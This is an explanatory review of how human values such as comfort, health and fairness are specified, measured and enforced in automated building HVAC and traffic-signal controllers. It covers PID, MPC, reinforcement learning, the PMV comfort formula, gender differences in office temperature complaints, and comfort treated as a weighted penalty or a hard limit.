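# Specifying and verifying human values in AI-controlled buildings and urban systems

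## What automated buildings and city systems decide, and for whom

A building automation system is the network of sensors, controllers and software that runs a building's equipment, chiefly its heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) and often its lighting and car chargers. City departments run similar systems for traffic signals. These systems constantly make small decisions, such as opening a valve a little further or keeping a light green four seconds longer. Together, these decisions determine how warm thirty people are in a classroom, how stale the air gets, how long somebody waits at a kerb in the rain, and how much electricity a district draws on a hot evening when the grid has little spare capacity.

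These decisions affect energy costs and carbon emissions. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis et al., 2025) attributes about 15% of global greenhouse gas emissions and on the order of $1 trillion a year in energy bills to HVAC. Much of the research on better control has therefore aimed to use less energy, or to use it at cheaper hours. But the people affected also want other things, and they disagree with one another. Somebody has to choose which wants the system serves, write them in a form a machine can act on, and check the result.

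### One step in an office and one at a junction

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-storey teaching building in Burnaby, Canada, as its reference plant. One of the building's air-handling units serves six classrooms and an office area. A fan pulls a mixture of outdoor air and returned room air through a filter, across a heating coil and a cooling coil, and into the ducts. A motorised damper at each zone controls how much of this air enters.

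Suppose the sensor in an office like this one reads 20.2 °C. The controller has a setpoint, or target value, of 21 °C, so the error is 0.8 °C. It turns that error into a command with the proportional-integral law, which most HVAC loops use in some form:

u(t) = K · [ e(t) + (1/T) · ∫ e dt ]

Here e is the error, u is the command to the valve or damper, and K and T are tuning numbers. The first term responds to the current error. The second adds up past errors, so a room that stays slightly cold gets steadily more heat. In winter the command opens a hot-water valve, the coil warms the air, and the air warms the room over the next several minutes. Then the sensor takes another reading and the step repeats.

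A person entered the 21 °C setpoint in a schedule, and the control loop contains no record of why. At one test facility in the same review, the heating setpoint is 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 60 °F (about 15.6 °C) the rest of the time, so anyone working there at 11 p.m. gets the lower setpoint.

A traffic signal's control loop runs in seconds. A wire coil under the road, or a camera, detects an approaching car. A typical vehicle-responsive controller extends the green by a few seconds for each arriving car, until the gap between cars exceeds a set length or the green reaches its maximum. The signal then turns amber, all directions show red for a moment, and the next movement gets a green. At many junctions, the controller does not register people on foot until they press a button. Like the 21 °C, the maximum green, the gap, and the walking speed an engineer assumed when timing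 the crossing are somebody's judgements stored as numbers.

### The parties

*Ten questions concerning human-building interaction research for improving the quality of life* (Becerik-Gerber, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) describes occupants' needs as changeable and often in conflict, and groups owners, managers and local governments as the authorities over a building. The electricity grid and the street outside bring the number of parties to at least six.

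| Party | Usually wants | Usual hold on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants | Comfort, healthy air, privacy, some say over the room | A thermostat if there is one, otherwise a complaint |
| Owners | Low bills, space that lets, equipment that lasts | The budget and the design brief |
| Facility managers | Few complaints, few alarms, equipment they understand | Setpoints, schedules, overrides |
| Utilities | Less demand, or later demand, when the grid is strained | Prices, contracts, requests to cut use |
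| City departments | Traffic that moves, safe crossings, lower emissions | Signal timings, codes, permits |
| Passers-by | A short wait, a safe crossing, clean air | A push button, or nothing |

The operator, who runs the system, is usually the facility manager. Public goals, such as a stable grid or clean air, concern people outside the building. California has an unusually specific goal of making 7 gigawatts of electricity demand movable to another hour by 2030. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control*, by Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, explains how an office can contribute. It cools its concrete and furniture while power is cheap, then turns the equipment down or off during the expensive hours. This suits the utility and the owner, but it may leave some occupants chilly at two o'clock and others too warm at six.

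A US Department of Energy (2024) report on building controls lists, among the reasons utilities hesitate to pay for better controls, that operators can easily undo the energy savings when they respond to occupants' complaints. To the occupants who complained, the same change looks like the system is finally working.

### How four kinds of controller choose an action

Fixed rules are the oldest and most common form of control. Some use thresholds. In one ventilation system that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, the damper is 45% open when carbon dioxide is at or below 750 parts per million, 70% open above that and up to 900, and fully open above 900. Others are continuous laws like the one above, whose full version adds a third term for the error's rate of change and is called PID. Fixed rules are inexpensive to implement, and anyone with the manual can read them, but they react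 to what has already happened and don't account for tomorrow's weather.

Model predictive control (MPC) plans heating and cooling over the coming hours, using a mathematical model of how the building warms and cools, plus forecasts of weather and prices. At every step, the software searches for the sequence of actions that costs least, for example by minimising the sum of price times energy, while keeping the predicted temperature within a comfort band, the range defined as acceptable. It carries out only the first action, takes new measurements, and solves the problem again. MPC usually adjusts the setpoints of the older loops, which still operate the valves.

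A reinforcement learning (RL) controller learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many trials it adjusts its policy (its rule for going from readings to actions) to maximise the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a factor below one that makes later rewards count for less. The designers have to express everything they care about through the reward. Trials in an occupied building affect the people inside, so most developers first train the controller in a simulator or on past data. RL and MPC overlap, since some RL controllers learn a model and then plan with it.

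A language-model agent uses the kind of model behind chatbots. The model takes in text, such as sensor logs, manuals and complaints, and produces text that other software converts into a setpoint or a call to a simulation tool. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one office system that also takes in overhead heat maps of the room. An occupant or operator can tell the agent what they want without turning it into a formula. But repeated runs can give different answers, and each decision can take seconds or longer. The review finds that prompting alone cannot enforce limits on comfort or equipment, so another layer has to enforce them.

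### What runs real buildings in 2026

Automated buildings and city systems mostly follow fixed rules. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that PID-type controllers remain the most widely used at the lower level of control, and that the two-term version is virtually standard on digital systems.

Model predictive control (MPC) has been tested in real buildings but is not yet widely used. Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 papers on MPC and reinforcement learning for HVAC, of which 4% report tests in real buildings. They judge that 71% of those tests used protocols that may give unreliable estimates of performance. In the tests they trust, average cost savings were 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Pritoni and colleagues report on four more projects, carried out in California from 2022 to 2025 in a house, a set of small commercial buildings, a large office and a university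 campus. MPC cut the electrical load under its control by 30% to 80% during six-hour windows of fictitious high prices. Several companies now sell predictive control, but Pritoni and colleagues still describe market adoption as limited. They attribute this to the labour involved, since each installation needs its own model and something close to a "PhD-in-the-loop" to look after it.

RL has been tested less, at least in homes. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted a total of 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed RL trials in residential buildings. They then ran each method for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant setpoint, MPC saved 18.1% of heat-pump energy (margin of error 4.4 to 30.9%) and RL saved 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%), but these ranges are too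 wide for the ranking to mean much. The difference in comfort was clearer. RL kept the house cooler and drew three reports of discomfort, while MPC kept comfort acceptable. One house cannot settle which method is better, but the trial shows that a controller can save energy partly by letting people get cold.

Almost all the peer-reviewed evidence on language models in buildings comes from simulations, laboratory studies and records of past operation rather than live operation. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies indexed up to March 2026 and found four pilots and no sustained operation. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 were tested only in simulation. The review excludes preprints and vendors' demonstrations, so it probably undercounts what companies are doing. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reported in October that Honeywell was piloting a system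 of AI agents at six sites, including a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and a US university. Customers can run the system in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it at any time. The announcement gives no results and does not specify which mode each site uses, so it is evidence that agents are being used in real buildings, but not of what they decide there.

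### Value, proxy, specification, and two kinds of check

A *value* is something people consider worth protecting or promoting, such as comfort, health, privacy, fairness or low emissions. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a value, as air temperature does for comfort. A *specification* is a written statement, in words, numbers or logic, of what a system must do or avoid. *Verification* means checking that the system meets its specification, while *validation* means checking that the specification captures what the people affected want and need.

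Verification and validation are easy to confuse. For example, the specification for an office of ten people requires the air to stay at 22 °C from eight until six. Every reading that month is 22 °C, but five of the ten people are cold. The system passes verification because it does what the specification requires, but validation fails because the specification does not describe a room these ten people can work in. A faster valve or a better algorithm will not help them, because the controller has no error left to correct. Now suppose the temperature drifts up to 23.5 °C and everyone takes off their coats. The system now fails verification, and the occupants' comfort is evidence that 22 °C was the wrong requirement.

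*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives an example from outside buildings of a rule that suited one community but not another. The paper represents a value as a branching structure, with the abstract word at the top and properties that a machine can verify at the tips. Its example is fairness in uHelp, an app through which neighbours ask each other for favours. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody should ask for more help than they volunteer, which software can check by counting. The designers then discussed the app with a group that supports older people, who mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. The old rule would class them all as unfair, even though the software counted correctly. This group wanted fairness to mean an even workload among the volunteers. A similar mismatch can occur in a building when a new tenant inherits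 the previous tenant's setpoints.

### Where the chain can break

A value reaches an occupant through a chain: value, proxy, number, action, check. Each link can fail while the others hold.

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a survey of research on aligning AI with human values, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) observe that guidelines too often describe values in vague language, which different developers will interpret differently. For example, "comfortable" becomes air temperature because temperature sensors are cheap, which leaves out draughts, sunshine and what people are wearing. Even a good proxy can fail. Outdoor air is a reasonable stand-in for healthy air, but not when it contains wildfire smoke. During the 2024 Californian wildfires, staff at the large office in Pritoni and colleagues' trials closed the outdoor dampers by hand, and the researchers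 had to write a "smoke mode" so that the controller could plan without fresh air.

A designer who uses temperature as a proxy for comfort has to specify how far it may stray, and an optimiser will use that leeway to meet its objective. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a two-zone building through five very cold days. Their controller could let one zone depart from its usual temperature by 1 °C while people were home and awake, and by 2 °C otherwise. It kept that zone at the lowest permitted temperature most of the time because that was cheapest. An occupant who agrees to "give or take a degree" probably expects the temperature to vary around its usual value.

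A controller can have the right number and still take the wrong action. If a heating loop stays active overnight while the plant is off, the integral term in the control law above keeps accumulating error for hours, which engineers call windup. In Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues' simulation of an eight-hour shutdown, the valve was then stuck fully open in the morning, and the room overshot its 21 °C setpoint by more than 6 °C. Switching the controller off along with the plant kept the overshoot below half a degree.

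Finally, a check on a controller's savings can mislead if it measures only the zone being controlled. In the two-zone simulation, heating the controlled zone cost $8.34 under the new controller and $10.17 under the old one, an apparent saving of $1.83, or 18%. But the controlled zone was cooler and drew heat through the wall from its neighbour, whose heating bill rose by $1.21, so the building as a whole saved only $0.62. Khabbazi and Kircher show that when prices change slowly, the overstatement divided by the true saving equals α₁₂/α₁₀, where α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the two zones and α₁₀ how easily it passes from the controlled zone to the outdoors. Here that is 90/45, or 2, so the true saving is about a third of the reported one. For a room with no outside wall, the ratio is infinite and none of the reported saving is real. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial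 buildings, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of those explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring zones. If the zones belonged to two tenants with separate meters, the check would also fail to show that one tenant's saving came partly from raising the other's bill.

### The charge against "smart" buildings, and the reply

Some critics think the problem starts before any of these links, with designers' goals. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Centred Smart Buildings*, Mitchell Finnigan (2020) draws on three case studies at Newcastle University in England to argue that smart-building design has so far put automation and efficiency ahead of occupants' needs. Finnigan objects to treating occupants as a problem to be solved, and calls for technology that supports human decision-making and gives people a part in running the building.

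Control engineers can reply that their controllers pursue efficiency only within limits set to protect comfort. In three of the four Californian projects, the controller minimises energy cost, in some cases alongside other aims, and comfort is a constraint that even the cheapest plan has to meet. In the fourth, the campus, the constraint was that the controller must not affect the cooling systems downstream. Some results support this reply. The large office kept steadier temperatures under MPC than under its old controller, and the small commercial buildings were warmer on winter mornings because the system heated them before people arrived.

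The reply answers the claim that efficiency outranks comfort in the calculation well, provided that the software must keep to the comfort constraint and cannot break it for a small penalty. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about who decides. Pritoni and colleagues' summary of the projects lists "maintain comfort" without saying what temperature band that meant or who chose it. Steadier temperatures are a result about the proxy for comfort, and the five cold people in the 22 °C office already have a perfectly steady temperature. A cost-minimising controller will also tend to settle at the cheapest edge of its band, which in winter is the cold edge, so the choice of that edge matters more to them than it did under a thermostat that aimed for the middle.

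## Comfort as a number, and whose comfort it describes

The limits of a comfort band often come from a formula that the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published in 1970. He put volunteers in climate chambers, asked them how warm or cold they felt, and fitted an equation to their answers. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) reports that there were 1,396 subjects, mainly of college age. Engineers still use the equation to design offices, schools and hospitals, and researchers use it to grade AI controllers.

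### Fanger's predicted mean vote

The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale: cold (−3), cool (−2), slightly cool (−1), neutral (0), slightly warm (+1), warm (+2) and hot (+3). The predicted mean vote (PMV) is the average answer the formula predicts for a group of people in the same conditions.

The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 7730, *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), sets out the formula's six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, humidity, air speed, and mean radiant temperature, which is roughly how warm the surrounding walls, windows and ceiling are. The other two are the person's activity and clothing. Activity is measured as metabolic rate in met, where 1 met is 58.15 watts per square metre of skin, about the heat someone produces sitting still. Clothing is measured as insulation in clo. A business suit is about 1 clo, and light trousers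 with a short-sleeved shirt are about 0.5.

PMV = (0.303 · e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) · L

M is the metabolic rate in watts per square metre. L is the thermal load: the heat the body produces, minus the heat it would lose in that room if its skin temperature and sweating were at the levels of a comfortable person. A second formula turns the vote into a predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD), where "dissatisfied" means anyone who would vote +2 or higher, or −2 or lower:

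PPD = 100 − 95 · e^(−0.03353·PMV⁴ − 0.2179·PMV²)

This example uses the 22 °C office from the previous section, with walls at air temperature, 50% humidity and nearly still air (0.1 metres per second). Desk work is about 1.2 met, so M is 69.8 and the bracket in the first formula comes to 0.0526. Someone in 0.5 clo loses about 23.4 watts per square metre through breathing and skin moisture, and another 61.8 from the surface of their clothes. The load is 69.8 − 23.4 − 61.8 = −15.4, so PMV is 0.0526 × (−15.4) = −0.81. The exponent in the second formula is then −0.157, and e to that power is 0.854, so PPD is 100 − 95 × 0.854, or about 19%.

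If the same person wears a suit, the load rises to about +1.8, PMV rises to +0.1, and PPD falls to 5%. The room has not changed, so a thermostat would record 22 °C in both cases.

The lowest PPD the formula can give is 5 per cent, because at a PMV of zero the exponential equals one and 100 − 95 = 5. Fanger's subjects differed enough that some were too warm or too cold even at the best temperature for the group. In an office of forty people, 5 per cent is two people, and no setpoint will satisfy them along with everyone else.

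Designers commonly accept a PMV between −0.5 and +0.5, which corresponds to a PPD of about 10% or less. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a paper on a language-model controller for heating and cooling, scores controllers by the share of occupied readings outside that range. It points out that an earlier study reported lower violation rates because it used a wider range, ±0.7. A controller can therefore score better under wider limits without making occupants more comfortable.

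### The adaptive model, and how ASHRAE 55 uses both

Fanger's volunteers couldn't open a window. People who can, and who dress for the weather, accept a wider range of temperatures, and the range shifts with the season. The adaptive model describes this with a straight line:

T = 0.31 · T_out + 17.8

T is the middle of the acceptable indoor range in °C, and T_out is the average outdoor temperature over the past week to a month. About 80% of occupants should find temperatures within 3.5 °C of T acceptable. The range is about 19 to 26 °C when T_out is 15 °C, and about 22 to 29 °C when T_out is 25 °C.

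ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes the main American comfort standard, Standard 55, *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2023). It contains a "standard" method built on PMV and an adaptive method, with a flow chart for choosing between them. It does not mandate setpoints, because clothing and activity vary. Its stated purpose is to satisfy a majority of occupants, and it covers healthy adults.

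In an addendum to an earlier edition, ASHRAE (2020) limited the adaptive method to spaces where occupants control the natural ventilation and are free to change what they wear, no heating or cooling is running, and the average outdoor temperature is between 10 and 33.5 °C. The addendum dropped a ban on using the method in buildings that have air conditioning installed, but kept the ban on running the air conditioning to reach an adaptive target.

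That last rule matters for an automated controller. Suppose the outdoor average is 25 °C and the office is at 28 °C. With the windows open and the chiller off, the room passes. If the controller shuts the windows and runs the chiller to hold the same 28 °C, the standard method applies. PMV for someone in light clothing and still air is then about +1.0, and the room fails. The rule makes sense because the wider adaptive range describes people who have some control over the room. A designer who gives an energy-saving controller that range in a sealed building is using it where the standard does not allow it.

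### How well predicted votes match real ones

Cheung and colleagues tested PMV on the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which pools more than 50 field studies from around the world. Of its 107,583 records, 56,771 had both an occupant's vote and the measurements needed to predict it. PMV matched the vote on the seven-point scale 34% of the time, and its average error was one point. When it predicted "cold", it was right 7% of the time.

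Fanger meant PMV to predict the average vote of a group, so one person's vote may be an unfair test of it. Cheung and colleagues averaged the real votes at each predicted level and found that the averages rose by only 0.41 of a point for each point of PMV. Rooms that the formula predicts will feel hot or cold therefore mostly feel slightly warm or slightly cool to the people in them. An operator who trusts the formula will keep the temperature within a narrower range than people need, and pay for the extra energy.

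PMV also erred in the middle of the scale, where controllers aim. In rooms where PMV predicted a neutral sensation, about a quarter of the votes were "unacceptable", compared with the 5% that PPD predicts. Among people who themselves voted neutral, the figure was about 5%. So near neutral, PPD is accurate when it is based on the sensation people report, and most of the error comes from predicting that sensation.

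Cut-offs on air temperature alone, fitted by machine learning, were right 43% of the time, more often than PMV. But the fitted model classified everything from 18 to 30 °C as neutral, and it did only slightly better than always guessing "neutral", which would have been right about 41% of the time by the database's counts. That guess would be useless to a controller, which has to detect when people are *not* comfortable.

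Some of the error may come from the inputs, since field researchers have to estimate clothing and activity, and Cheung and colleagues could not separate this from error in the formula itself. A typical building controller has a temperature sensor on a wall and no information about anyone's clothes, so its estimates should be worse than a trained researcher's. Newer data show a problem of similar size. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* used 41,977 Chinese records and found 41.2% accuracy in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling.

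The two standards bodies have responded differently. ASHRAE removed PPD from Standard 55 in 2017. ISO kept it in the 2025 edition of ISO 7730 but deleted the passages on adaptation and diversity. The new edition refers readers to companion documents that cover people with disabilities and ethnic, national and geographical differences.

### Cold offices and the average man

Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015), in *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, argued that one of the inputs to the PMV formula is biased by sex. The standard metabolic rates are based on an average man, whom National Geographic described as 40 years old and 70 kg, and may overestimate women's rates by up to 35%. The evidence included measurements of 16 young women doing sedentary work. If the person in a suit at 22 °C produces 0.89 met instead of the assumed 1.2, PMV drops from +0.1 to −0.9.

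REHVA, a federation of European heating and ventilation engineers, objected in a published reply that the researchers had tested no men for comparison, and that the chamber studies behind the standards used equal numbers of each sex. In two of those studies combined, 488 men preferred 25.4 °C on average and 488 women preferred 25.8 °C. In another, 32 men preferred 25.0 °C on average and 32 women preferred 25.1 °C. Everyone did the same sedentary activity in similar clothing. On this view, "1.2 met" is a label for desk work, and the formula was already fitted to women's votes as well as men's. If so, the calculation above is wrong to correct the label for women without changing the rest of the formula.

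I see no reason in these figures to think that the average woman and the average man prefer very different temperatures when they wear the same clothes.

 

Office workers do not all wear the same clothing, though, as the people in the chambers did, and offices are often colder than the chambers were. REHVA accepts that women report more dissatisfaction than men in the same rooms, citing a meta-analysis that found a ratio of 1.74 (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 1.89), with the widest gap in cool conditions. REHVA attributes most of the gap to women's lighter summer clothing and to thermostats set below the recommended range.

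The largest body of evidence on this comes from Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021), who analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 US office buildings, collected between 2000 and 2019, in *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*. Thirty-eight percent of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, against the 20% that comfort standards allow. The odds of dissatisfaction were 1.8 times as high for women as for men. Even in summer, dissatisfied occupants were more likely to call their office too cold than too hot, and men made only 24% of the summer complaints about cold. About 42% of women said the temperature interfered with their work.

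The survey sample was not random, and 45% of the surveys came from California, so Parkinson and colleagues also collected 16,791 tweets about cold offices. They inferred the authors' sex from their names where they could, and women had written 66% of those tweets, though women were an estimated 55% of US Twitter users. The tweets provide little evidence about heat because the researchers searched for "freezing" and "cold". Neither dataset can establish why the offices were cold.

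The two sides are closer on the practical question than the headlines suggested. Parkinson and colleagues recommend raising summer thermostats to the range in the guidelines, and REHVA also thinks many offices are kept below it. In the worked example, Fanger's formula gives a 22 °C office a score of −0.81, which is already too cold, when the calculation uses the clothes people actually wear in July. Much of the harm to women can therefore come from an operator who ignores the standard or who assumes that people wear suits when applying it.

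Sex is a poor guide to what a particular person wants, so raising the temperature for women as a group would be too simple. *The effect of biological sex on cool seeking behavior* found that young women exposed to heat also sought cooling more than men did, at comparable rises in body temperature. In August, ASHRAE (2026) added a suggested survey question to Standard 55 on whether people usually feel colder or hotter than others. The answers can help a manager decide where people should sit, or who should get a personal comfort system, such as a desk fan or a heated chair.

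A second addendum that month changed how many people must answer a comfort survey. ASHRAE (2026) now requires n = 96 / (1 + 95/P) answers from a population of P, which is 50 answers for 100 people and 88 for 1,000. The old rule required more than 350 answers from the 1,000. The new sample is large enough to estimate the overall share of dissatisfied people to within ten percentage points, but too small to show much about small groups of occupants. If 50 of the 1,000 occupants feel the cold badly, a random sample of 88 will include four or five of them on average.

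### One model per person

A personal comfort model predicts how one person, rather than an average occupant, will answer a comfort question, usually whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or unchanged. It bases the prediction on that person's past answers and on readings such as room temperature, skin temperature or heart rate.

Collecting enough comfort votes from each person is difficult. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, report that earlier studies estimated a need for 60 to 200 votes per person. In their own four-week field study, 72 office workers wore a smart watch and a ring, kept sensors at home and at work, and received seven short surveys a day. Participants averaged 110 usable votes each, but only 6.8 of those were for the person's rarest answer, and more than half of participants had fewer than five votes for it. People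 are mostly comfortable, so even a month of surveys captures few of the moments of discomfort that a controller most needs to predict.

This imbalance also makes weak models look good. One person in an older Singapore dataset gave 231 votes, 225 of them "no change". That person's model was 97% accurate but never correctly predicted a request for warmer or cooler air. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also used a score that weights the three answers equally. Random guessing would score 0.33 if the answers were equally common. Personal models had a median score of 0.51 on the Singapore data and 0.41 on the new data. They beat every alternative, but 0.41 is modest given that participants wore sensors for a month.

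Quintana and colleagues had earlier proposed a shortcut, the cohort model, which assigns a newcomer to a group of similar people and uses the group's votes to predict the newcomer's. Some versions needed only a personality questionnaire. In the replication, every cohort model scored below 0.33, and their plain accuracy was about the same as that of always predicting "no change". Hirsch and colleagues also found errors in the original analysis, including information that leaked into the models' inputs. The replication covers only part of the first study because one of the two original datasets was unavailable, but the new, larger dataset does not support cohort models either.

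A better algorithm seems unlikely to remove the need for votes. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) compared several types of model on wearable data and found no significant overall difference between them, though the best one differed from person to person. Personal models also don't determine which temperature a shared room should have. If five people vote −1 and five vote +1, the average is zero, which means neutral, although nobody in the room is neutral. How to choose one temperature for them is a question of fairness, which a later section discusses.

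*ThermoKiosk* (Clear, Mitchell Finnigan and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that showed office workers their disagreement about temperature instead of averaging it. The researchers put buttons with labels such as "I'm a bit cold" in a 26-person university office with a history of complaints, and displayed the past hour's votes above the heating controls. Staff pressed the buttons 629 times in three weeks. In interviews, several said that colleagues had started asking one another before changing the temperature. The trial was small, and people in more discomfort probably pressed more often, but the votes were useful without any model.

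### What the number leaves out

PMV describes the body as a whole. Someone can be neutral overall and still have a draught on the neck or cold feet, so ISO sets separate limits for local discomfort. The formula also takes clothing as an input, although a dress code or uniform may dictate what someone wears. Harmon and Shell (2025) argue that workplace policies, social norms and differences in power affect both what people wear and whether they feel able to adjust the thermostat.

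The larger omission is every aspect of comfort other than heat. *Revealing the gaps in multi-domain comfort control* (Salehi, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) started from 972 papers on building control and kept 125. Only 15 of those described a controller that combined more than one aspect of the indoor environment with energy use. All 15 covered temperature, two covered light, one covered air quality and none covered sound.

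The count of 15 seems too high, because by the review's tally at most three of the 15 can have had a second aspect besides temperature. The screening also discarded 725 papers for resembling others in the set, keeping the more cited one of each pair, so the 125 don't cover the whole field. These problems probably don't account for the emphasis on temperature, and Salehi and colleagues found that many of the controllers reduced comfort to a single variable with a fixed setpoint.

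The omission can change what a controller does. Heating outdoor air in winter and cooling it in summer takes energy. If a controller's objective contains only temperature and energy, and no separate rule protects the fresh-air supply, the controller can easily improve its score by closing the outdoor damper and letting the air get stale while the room stays at 22 °C.

Asking people to vote on air quality too would work for some aspects of it, such as smell. But a ventilation minimum also protects people from things they may not notice, including fine particles, some toxic gases and other people's infections. Votes record how people feel, which makes them good evidence about comfort but poor evidence about exposure. Even complaints about air may partly be about temperature. Parkinson and colleagues found a similar split between women and men on both, and suggest that temperature affects how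 people judge the air.

Health limits differ in kind from preferences. If all ten people in an office say they like 24 °C, that is the right temperature for the office, whatever the standard assumed. But the room needs fresh air even if all ten say the air is fine with the ventilation off. One person also cannot waive the limit for everyone, because others breathe the same air. The scope of ASHRAE Standard 55 reflects this distinction by excluding air quality, sound and lighting and forbidding use of the standard to override any safety or health requirement. A controller can reasonably trade preferences against energy use, but a health minimum calls for a limit that no energy saving can override. The next section sets out this distinction mathematically.

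At 29 °C, a healthy thirty-year-old may only be uncomfortable, while a frail eighty-five-year-old may be at risk without feeling especially hot. Standard 55 covers only healthy adults, so a care home that copies its comfort band from an office needs a separate health limit for the same sensor's readings. Residents should be able to vote to change the comfort band, but the health limit should change only on medical advice.

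## Values as weights and values as limits in a controller's objective

The difference between a preference and a health minimum matters when a designer writes an optimising controller's objective, the number it tries to minimise. (An RL reward is equivalent, except that the controller tries to maximise it.) The designer can include a human value in the objective as a weighted penalty, which engineers call a soft constraint, or set it as a separate limit on which actions are acceptable, which they call a hard constraint.

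### One comfort band, written twice

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote both versions for the same simulated house. Time runs in quarter-hour steps, numbered k. In step k the house is at temperature T_k, and the comfort band runs from L_k to U_k. The discomfort c_k is the number of degrees outside the band:

c_k = max(0, L_k − T_k) + max(0, T_k − U_k)

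If the band is 21 to 24 °C and the temperature is 20.2 °C, c_k is 0.8. Engineers add up discomfort over time in Kelvin-hours, where one Kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour.

The hard version is:

minimise the expected value of Σ ℓ_k, subject to c_k = 0 at every step k

Here ℓ_k is the energy used in step k, Σ adds up the steps, and the expected value averages over whatever the controller can't choose, such as the weather. The soft version is:

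minimise the expected value of Σ (ℓ_k + w · c_k)

The weight w is a positive number that the designer picks. The hard version rules out any plan that leaves the room even a tenth of a degree too cold, however much energy it saves. Under the soft version every plan is acceptable, and w sets the trade-off between degrees and energy.

### How a limit turns back into a weight

A small example with invented numbers shows how closely the two are related. Suppose that on one winter day, a house with D Kelvin-hours of discomfort uses

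E = 20 − 4D + 0.2D²

kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, for D between 0 and 10. Perfect comfort takes 20 kWh. With the heating off, E is zero and the house accumulates 10 Kelvin-hours. A soft controller minimises E + wD, and setting the derivative to zero gives D = 10 − 2.5w. With w = 2, the family gets 5 Kelvin-hours of discomfort and uses 5 kWh.

Now suppose the family instead sets a limit that D may not exceed 5. The method of Lagrange multipliers moves the limit into the objective, which becomes E + λ(D − 5). The multiplier λ is the penalty for each Kelvin-hour above the limit. The term 5λ is the same whatever the controller does, so the best plan minimises E + λD, which is the soft problem with λ in place of w. The correct λ, here 2, is the one at which the best plan just meets the limit. It equals the energy the family would save, per Kelvin-hour, by tolerating slightly more discomfort.

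When conditions change, a fixed weight lets discomfort vary, while a fixed limit lets energy use vary to keep discomfort within the limit. If the heat pump is replaced with one half as efficient, every value of E doubles. A weight of 2 now leaves the family with 7.5 Kelvin-hours, because reducing discomfort takes twice as much energy and the weight on discomfort has not risen. The limit still gives 5 Kelvin-hours, but the multiplier rises to 4.

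In the original house, a weight of 4 already removes all the discomfort, so 40 or 400 would produce the same plan. Engineers call a penalty exact when its weight is large enough to reproduce the solution under a hard limit, whenever one exists. This works for a penalty that grows in proportion to the violation. Many MPC controllers square the violation instead, so the first hundredth of a degree adds almost nothing to the penalty and a small violation can remain worthwhile at any weight.

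An RL controller can't solve for λ on paper, so the training procedure searches for it:

λ ← λ + η (D̂ − d)

D̂ is the current estimate of discomfort, d is the limit, and η is a small step size. The multiplier λ rises while D̂ is above d and falls while it is below. The designer also caps λ at λ_max.

### Twelve weights in a Brussels house

Liebeskind and colleagues used a house from BOPTEST, an open collection of detailed building simulations. It has a floor area of 192 square metres, underfloor heating from a 15 kW heat pump, and no cooling. A family of five lives there and is out from 07:00 to 20:00 on weekdays. The comfort band is centred on 22.5 °C. For each two-week run, the researchers randomly chose how far the band extended on either side, from 0.5 to 3 °C while the family was home and from 3 to 10 °C while it was out. Within each run, they gave every controller the same band.

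They compared MPC with two standard RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Each controller ran the soft version at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. For the hard version, MPC used a penalty weight of 1,000, and the two RL algorithms used Lagrange multipliers capped at 100. The table gives averages over three two-week test periods outside summer, with energy converted to kWh for the whole house.

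| Controller | Version | Energy (kWh) | Discomfort (Kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional thermostat-style control | – | 480 | 59.1 |
| MPC | Soft, w = 2 | 415 | 6.5 |
| SAC | Soft, w = 2 | 405 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | Soft, w = 2 | 409 | 14.3 |
| SAC | Soft, w = 100 | 595 | 3.8 |
| DDPG | Soft, w = 100 | 543 | 5.2 |
| MPC | Hard | 442 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Hard (multiplier) | 540 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | Hard (multiplier) | 530 | 12.7 |

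The conventional controller did badly on comfort because it had no forecast of when the family would return. Half of the discomfort occurred in the two hours after the band changed.

At the lowest weights, the best plan was not to heat at all. The house then accumulated 2,390 Kelvin-hours in two weeks, an average of about 7 °C outside the band. With the paper's scaling, a weight of w makes one Kelvin-hour worth 4w kWh in this house, so a weight of 0.02 justifies using only 0.08 kWh to avoid one. Heating takes more energy than that, but the family could not have known this from the weight alone. MPC began to heat at a weight between 0.07 and 0.107, and the learners began at lower weights.

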